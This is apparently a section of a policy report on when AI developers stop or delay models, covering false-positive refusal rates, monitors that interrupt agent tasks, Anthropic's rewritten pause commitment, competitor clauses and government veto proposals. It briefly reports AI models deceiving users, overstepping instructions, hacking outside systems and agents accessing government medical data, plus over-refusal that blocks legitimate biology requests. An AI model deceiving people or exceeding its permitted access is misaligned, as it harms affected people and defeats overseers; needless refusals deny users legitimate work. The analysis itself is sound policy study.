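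AI helped novices much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions, coding and other digital work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work needs practical skill, which text cannot easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation by rereading the trial's transcripts and notebooks. According to the original analysis of the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many of the others failed at a purely analytical step, often after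 the models had given them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

Anthropic had none of this evidence in May 2025. Suppose it estimated a 5% chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold. By the break-even rule, the stricter protections were justified if an unprotected dangerous release would be more than 19 times as bad as unnecessary filters. That condition is easy to meet when the danger is a biological weapon and the filters affect few requests. The same 5% chance would have been a much weaker reason to abandon the model.

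Anthropic had said it might remove the protections if further study cleared Opus 4. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it considered biological risk a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. The laboratory evidence was ambiguous too, and more powerful models had appeared before that evidence was ready. A precaution that lasts until a slow study clears the model can therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

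### Delay, lost revenue and withheld benefits

During a stop, a developer loses only the additional revenue the new model would have brought in, because customers can keep paying for the old one. If that revenue is $10 million a day, a 27-day stop like Astra's would cost $270 million. The loss is larger if customers leave for good, and smaller if the stop prevents an accident that would have driven them away.

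Delaying a model does not always lower a company's share price. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. The shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, and the company announced other plans at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

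The loss to users can matter more than the loss to the company. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports OpenAI's admission that its limits on Astra's hacking ability would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their systems. If an attacker exploits a flaw that Astra would have found, the mistaken stop has caused the same kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A company that counts only its own lost sales will therefore underestimate the total loss from stopping a safe model.

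### Refusals of legitimate requests

Stricter filters let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back, but false positives then block individual harmless requests instead of whole safe models. Anthropic's published refusal rates for Claude have fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research behind the ASL-3 filters, reported that a version of them raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million, for an improved system.

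The rate of mistaken refusals can be low across all traffic but high in one field. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean blocking 38% of biology requests, and a rate of 0.05% would mean blocking 5%. Biologists might find the model useless without most customers noticing a problem.

For GPT models, the more serious interruptions may come during long tasks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for hacking or unauthorised behaviour, and could pause or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have to review the flagged action, but if software calls the model directly, the task stops. Axios' account of the warning includes no error rate, but even at a low rate, the chance of an interruption grows with the length of the task. If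 a monitor wrongly interrupted 1 action in 1,000, a task of 500 actions would have a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

### Rivals and ignored alarms

A stop also gives competitors time to catch up. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

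When a company stops a safe model, the public loses little if a rival with equally good safeguards releases a similar one. If the rival's safeguards are worse, the public gets a riskier model instead. Stopping can also help a company compete for staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August.

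Frequent false alarms do further harm because people learn to ignore them. This problem, known as alarm fatigue, occurs among hospital staff and may occur among plant operators. *Alarm Fatigue* (Sendelbach and Funk, 2013) cites research in which 72% to 99% of clinical alarms were false. A single-veto rule can produce a similar share of false alarms. In the earlier example with five reviewers and 10,000 models, the rule stopped about 4,200 models, of which only 200 were dangerous.

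If managers overrode 6% of those stops without being able to tell which were justified, they would release about 12 dangerous models. That is slightly more than a majority rule would release if managers always obeyed it, so a company that does not follow a strict rule nearly every time would be safer with a looser one.

### What a stop buys

A stop gives the company time to test and repair the model. It may also postpone the arrival of more dangerous AI, but by much less than the length of the stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

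The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, would start later, but researchers could keep improving their methods with existing models. The estimate also depends on a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A different forecast could change the value of a six-week delay.

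A rule that slows the research itself appears to gain more time. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

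These figures leave out most of what Anthropic wanted from the delay, which was time to improve its security and the model's alignment. If the company uses the six weeks well, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. Otherwise, a postponement of two or three days is a small benefit. Holding back a finished model may postpone dangerous capabilities even less than delaying its training, because employees can still use it for research.

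### How drug regulators could set the standard

Drug regulators face the same two losses. Approving a useless drug gives patients side effects with no benefit, and rejecting a good one leaves patients without treatment. American regulators usually accept about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, whatever the disease.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for each disease. Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug, β the chance of rejecting a good one, and p the probability beforehand that the drug works. The expected loss is then

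(1 − p) × α × (loss from approving a useless drug) + p × β × (loss from rejecting a good drug).

A more lenient standard raises α and lowers β, and the best standard minimizes the total loss. The loss estimates come from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

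A simpler calculation gives the relative losses that would justify each standard. If half of all drugs work and a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a good one at the usual 2.5% standard, that standard is best when approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. For the same trial, a 27.8% standard is best when rejecting a good drug is about 28 times as bad as approving a useless one.

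An AI company could likewise set a different standard for each hazard and each kind of release. It might accept weaker evidence of safety for a tool that defenders need urgently than for one that mainly saves office workers time. The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, and nobody has the data to estimate the largest possible loss. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and a regulator can estimate how many there will be.

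### Making false positives cheaper

A company can reduce the harm a false positive causes without making its tests less strict. Each remedy in the table reduces some of that harm but adds a risk.

| Remedy | Main saving | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Trusted users get the benefits early | A trusted user misuses or leaks access |
| Time limit on a stop | A doubtful finding cannot block a model forever | The limit expires before the tests find a danger |
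| Quick second test | Many false alarms end within days | A dangerous model gets another chance to pass |
| Written appeal | Reviewers can correct a mistaken finding | Managers use appeals to wear reviewers down |

Staged access works best when the people who benefit most are easy to identify. OpenAI's plan for wider access to Astra began with a group of trusted security professionals, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some of its ASL-3 filters after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the company's rules. Anthropic still monitors these users and can turn the filters back on. Such checks favour established organisations, so a student or a small foreign laboratory may lose more than a large company when access is restricted.

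The best length for a stop depends on how quickly new tests reduce doubt about the model's safety. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and each week of testing would catch half of the dangerous models that earlier tests missed. The first week is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than 198 times as bad as delaying a safe one by a week. Each week that finds no danger halves the odds that the model is dangerous, so this threshold doubles to 396 for the second week and 792 for the third. If releasing a dangerous model is 10,000 times as bad as a week's delay, the company should end the stop after six weeks without a finding. If every week's tests miss the same problems, the later weeks add little evidence. When a time limit expires, the company should therefore make a new decision rather than release the model automatically.

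Some dangers have no quick second test. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, took a team of four more than a year to complete, and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers in an account published by METR (2026). Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using the results to check how reliable the quick tests are. In the meantime, a company could release a model on the quick tests alone, provided that misuse was unlikely and the company could still tighten the safeguards, which it could not do after publishing the model's weights.

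The same account recommends building safeguards before anyone has shown they are needed. Engineers then have time to reduce mistaken refusals, and a later alarm may not have to delay the release. Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 had this advantage even if Opus 4 was below the threshold.

A written appeal suits findings that rest on a disputed interpretation, such as whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory. The developer should have to identify an error or supply new evidence. Someone other than the original reviewer or the managers who want the release should decide the appeal by a fixed date. The model stays on hold until the decision, so that filing an appeal does not by itself override the finding. If the company records each appeal and later tests the models involved, it begins to learn how often its reviewers are wrong.

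## Whether companies can bind themselves to stop, and what governments can block

A company can rewrite its own stopping rule if it finds the rule too burdensome. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause that had been part of its safety policy since 2023. People inside and outside the company then argued about whether an AI developer can usefully promise to stop. If it cannot, someone else, most likely a government, would have to hold the veto.

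### The pause commitment and its replacement

The first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's commitment to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". If a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the filters against such requests were not ready, Anthropic would have had to wait for them, even if a rival released a similar model in the meantime.

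Anthropic also hoped the rule would influence competitors and governments. It expected competitors to adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. It also expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade governments to act. Some of the later safeguards were too difficult for one company to build alone, and Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards.

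Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

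In the 2026 version, Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the protections it already had.

| Version | What Anthropic does by default | Effect of a careless competitor |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pauses until the required safeguards are ready | None, except in an extreme emergency |
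| October 2024 | Pauses until the required safeguards are ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| February 2026 | Keeps its existing protections and follows its own plans | Anthropic has no duty to delay, unless it has a clear lead |

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Two clauses in Anthropic's current policy can still require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

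The first clause applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it makes a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument themselves. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it has. (A further clause asks it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but this does not require a delay.)

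Neither duty to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival or cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Under the second clause, one unsafe competitor is enough to cancel the duty, the reverse of a single-veto rule. If each of five competitors independently had a 70% chance of producing convincing evidence of safety, the chance that all five did would be 17%.

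OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a comparable clause, but it keeps OpenAI's requirements in force when the company is uncertain about rivals, whereas Anthropic may proceed under the same uncertainty. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it can confirm that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

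Both companies' clauses are based on marginal risk, and both could let standards fall step by step. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival may feel free to lower its own again.

### The case for flexibility

Anthropic says it made the change partly because its thresholds were ambiguous. It protected Claude Opus 4 on the ground that "We could not rule it out". That is a weak argument to put to a competitor or a government, so a company that pauses on doubt alone may persuade nobody else to pause.

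Its main argument is that if careful developers stop and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, thinks that in the present political climate a lone pause would also make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

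A fixed rule can also require something that is not yet possible. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, which it considers "currently not possible". A company that had promised such security would have to stop for years or define the requirement so weakly that it could comply. Anthropic rejected the second option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

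Harsh consequences can also distort the findings. GovAI explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. In one of Tafveez's experiments, the o3 model inspected free evidence less often when a finding could cancel the project. Karnofsky expects a company to report risks more honestly if it does not have to stop whenever it admits that a risk is high.

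He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is the filters against biological weapons, because many teams had to cooperate to build them and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. He does not rule out a lone pause in some future situation, but he has little confidence that anyone could define that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

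GovAI's analysts initially disliked the rewrite but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The analysts preferred dropping the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

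### The case for a fixed rule

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, objected that the point of a commitment is to let others rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. A promise that a company keeps only while doing so is easy adds little to what it would have done anyway. Rivals and slow governments were foreseeable in 2023, so the pause commitment should have mattered under those conditions.

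Many people had believed the commitment. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens. When another critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move.

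Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new policy but concedes much of this complaint. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. He also accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety.

According to Thomas, Anthropic staff were discussing something like the new policy in January 2025, about 13 months before the company published it. The company's rules allow it to publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so outsiders who rely on the old text may get no warning. Requiring several months' notice before any change that weakens a stopping rule would give employees, customers and lawmakers time to respond.

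Most of the critics do not want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees that the company should have abandoned it. He and Mowshowitz argue that Anthropic should still be trusted less as a result, because otherwise companies have no reason to be careful about what they promise. The loss of trust could be serious if companies later need to believe one another to slow down together.

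Karnofsky believes that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz counters that, if so, a company that withdraws its promise to pause makes a legal requirement to pause less likely.

Discretion is also vulnerable to gradual pressure. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too slowly for any single moment to cause alarm. Commercial pressure makes this more likely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It also describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

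A weakness of fixed rules is that they give companies an incentive to hide dangerous findings. A company could address this by dropping the required pause, but it could also keep the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that the people who would lose money from it do not make that decision.

### What happened later in 2026

The new policy was tested on 10 November, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing relied on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

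Outside reviewers thought Anthropic might have passed the threshold months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The old policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to provide safeguards it had never fully defined, or pause. Under the new policy, the main consequences are security and monitoring projects, risk reports and outside review. The clauses about competitors probably do not require a delay either. OpenAI had a model rated High in AI self-improvement a week later, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close.

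Anthropic's willingness to declare that the threshold had been reached supports Karnofsky's view that companies are more candid when a finding does not force them to stop. But investors can sue over a misleading securities filing, so the company had another reason to be candid.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run and the pause on general release of new frontier models, though its policy required neither. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. After the rewrite, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks is a borderline case because forecasters expect the delay to gain so little time.

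The November pause is good evidence that a company without a fixed rule can still stop, but much weaker evidence that others can depend on it to do so. Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the pause from the policy, and nobody outside can prevent the company from ending it early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That halt condition depends on what the company's leaders believe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about building AI safely more than he argues for it.

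The public goals also had some success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It met this goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, though, and finding weaknesses in a filter is easier than fixing them. Less than two months later, it held back new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

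OpenAI's experience gives some support to fixed rules. Its written framework contributed to the costly pause over Astra in August, but the company announced a rewrite of the framework the same month. A written rule can help make a company stop, but the company can still change the rule.

### What existing laws allow

The European Union comes closest to an outside veto. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must not proceed with a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. They must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. However, they do not need an official's approval before release.

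The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, gives the European Commission a stronger power. If the Commission finds that a general-purpose model breaks the rules or raises serious concerns about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies that refuse up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They cover the European market, so they would not by themselves stop a company from releasing the model elsewhere or using it internally in California.

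California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let officials block a release. Its force therefore depends partly on what a company has promised. A company that breaks a firm stopping rule in its framework violates the law, but one that promised only to weigh the risks can comply by weighing them and going ahead. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so the February rewrite did not automatically change those duties.

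New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. The legislature first passed a version with a legal veto condition, which banned the release of a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later removed that ban in amendments agreed with the governor, and the law now relies on published frameworks, incident reports and fines.

Federal review in the United States has depended on cooperation, such as OpenAI's voluntary warning to the government about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the model, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports that the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President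 Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The text refers vaguely to future laws and gives no official the power to stop a model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A judge in Washington, D.C. would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

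Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

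The damage figures resemble those in SB 53, which California uses to define the risks companies must plan for and report on. The draft instead uses its figures to limit which models the government can stop. The word "imminent" makes that limit much stricter. OpenAI's first warning about Astra expressed only doubt and would probably not have satisfied a court. The government would also have struggled to block GPT-6.1 Astra, since a tendency to deceive users and overstep instructions is not by itself evidence of an imminent disaster.

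The courts would have to decide how likely a disaster must be to count as an imminent risk. If they required it to be more likely than not, a model with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people would pass, although its expected toll of 100 deaths is twice the draft's figure of 50. Under the break-even rule for stopping a model, a 50% standard makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is no worse than stopping a safe one. A lower standard would better reflect the possible losses.

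Many safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that it could even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. One concern is that the draft would override some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but doubts that it would be better than no new law, given how much state law it would displace.

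Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies that it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism. In late November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Unlike a power to block individual models, the last two would control how fast companies develop AI.

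### Whether a government should hold the veto

Jackson thinks scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right, but he is alarmed that OpenAI made the decision. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and after its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently waited weeks to tell officials. He also expects rivals to exploit any delay. Trailing companies have strong reasons to release their latest models despite safety concerns, so one company's good decision does not protect the public from the others. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

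A government veto would leave a company free to withhold its own model, a decision that one reader said only the company that created the model can make. OpenAI could still have scrapped GPT-6.1 for its own reasons, and the government could have blocked the release if OpenAI had decided to go ahead.

A more serious objection is that officials may decide badly. They may be slow, and Anthropic complains that federal action on AI safety has lagged far behind the technology. They may be ill-informed, because they depend on companies for access to unreleased models and for prompt reports of incidents. They may also decide for political reasons. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement and writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. An administration with a veto could approve a dangerous model from a company it favours, or block a safe one from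 a company that criticises it.

An outside veto would help most when several companies have similar models. In the earlier example, five developers each had an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous model, and there was a 67% chance that at least one released it. A regulator that independently caught 80% of such models and applied one decision to all five companies would cut that chance to about 13%. A regulator that only read the companies' own test reports would achieve much less, because it would share their mistakes.

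A regulator's false positives do more harm than a single company's because its decisions apply to every company it regulates. If five companies each independently stopped 10% of safe models, the chance that all five would hold back a similar safe model would be 1 in 100,000. A regulator with the same error rate would keep all five models off the market about 10% of the time. It still couldn't control foreign developers, which is why Anthropic recommends that countries agree on common standards of evidence.

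Lawmakers could limit delays and opportunities for abuse by requiring stronger evidence for longer stops. For example, officials might hold a model for 30 days if they publicly identified a specific danger that the company's evidence had failed to rule out. A longer stop would need a judge's approval and stronger evidence from tests the company had not run itself. A 30-day hold would have been long enough for OpenAI to resolve its doubt about Astra.
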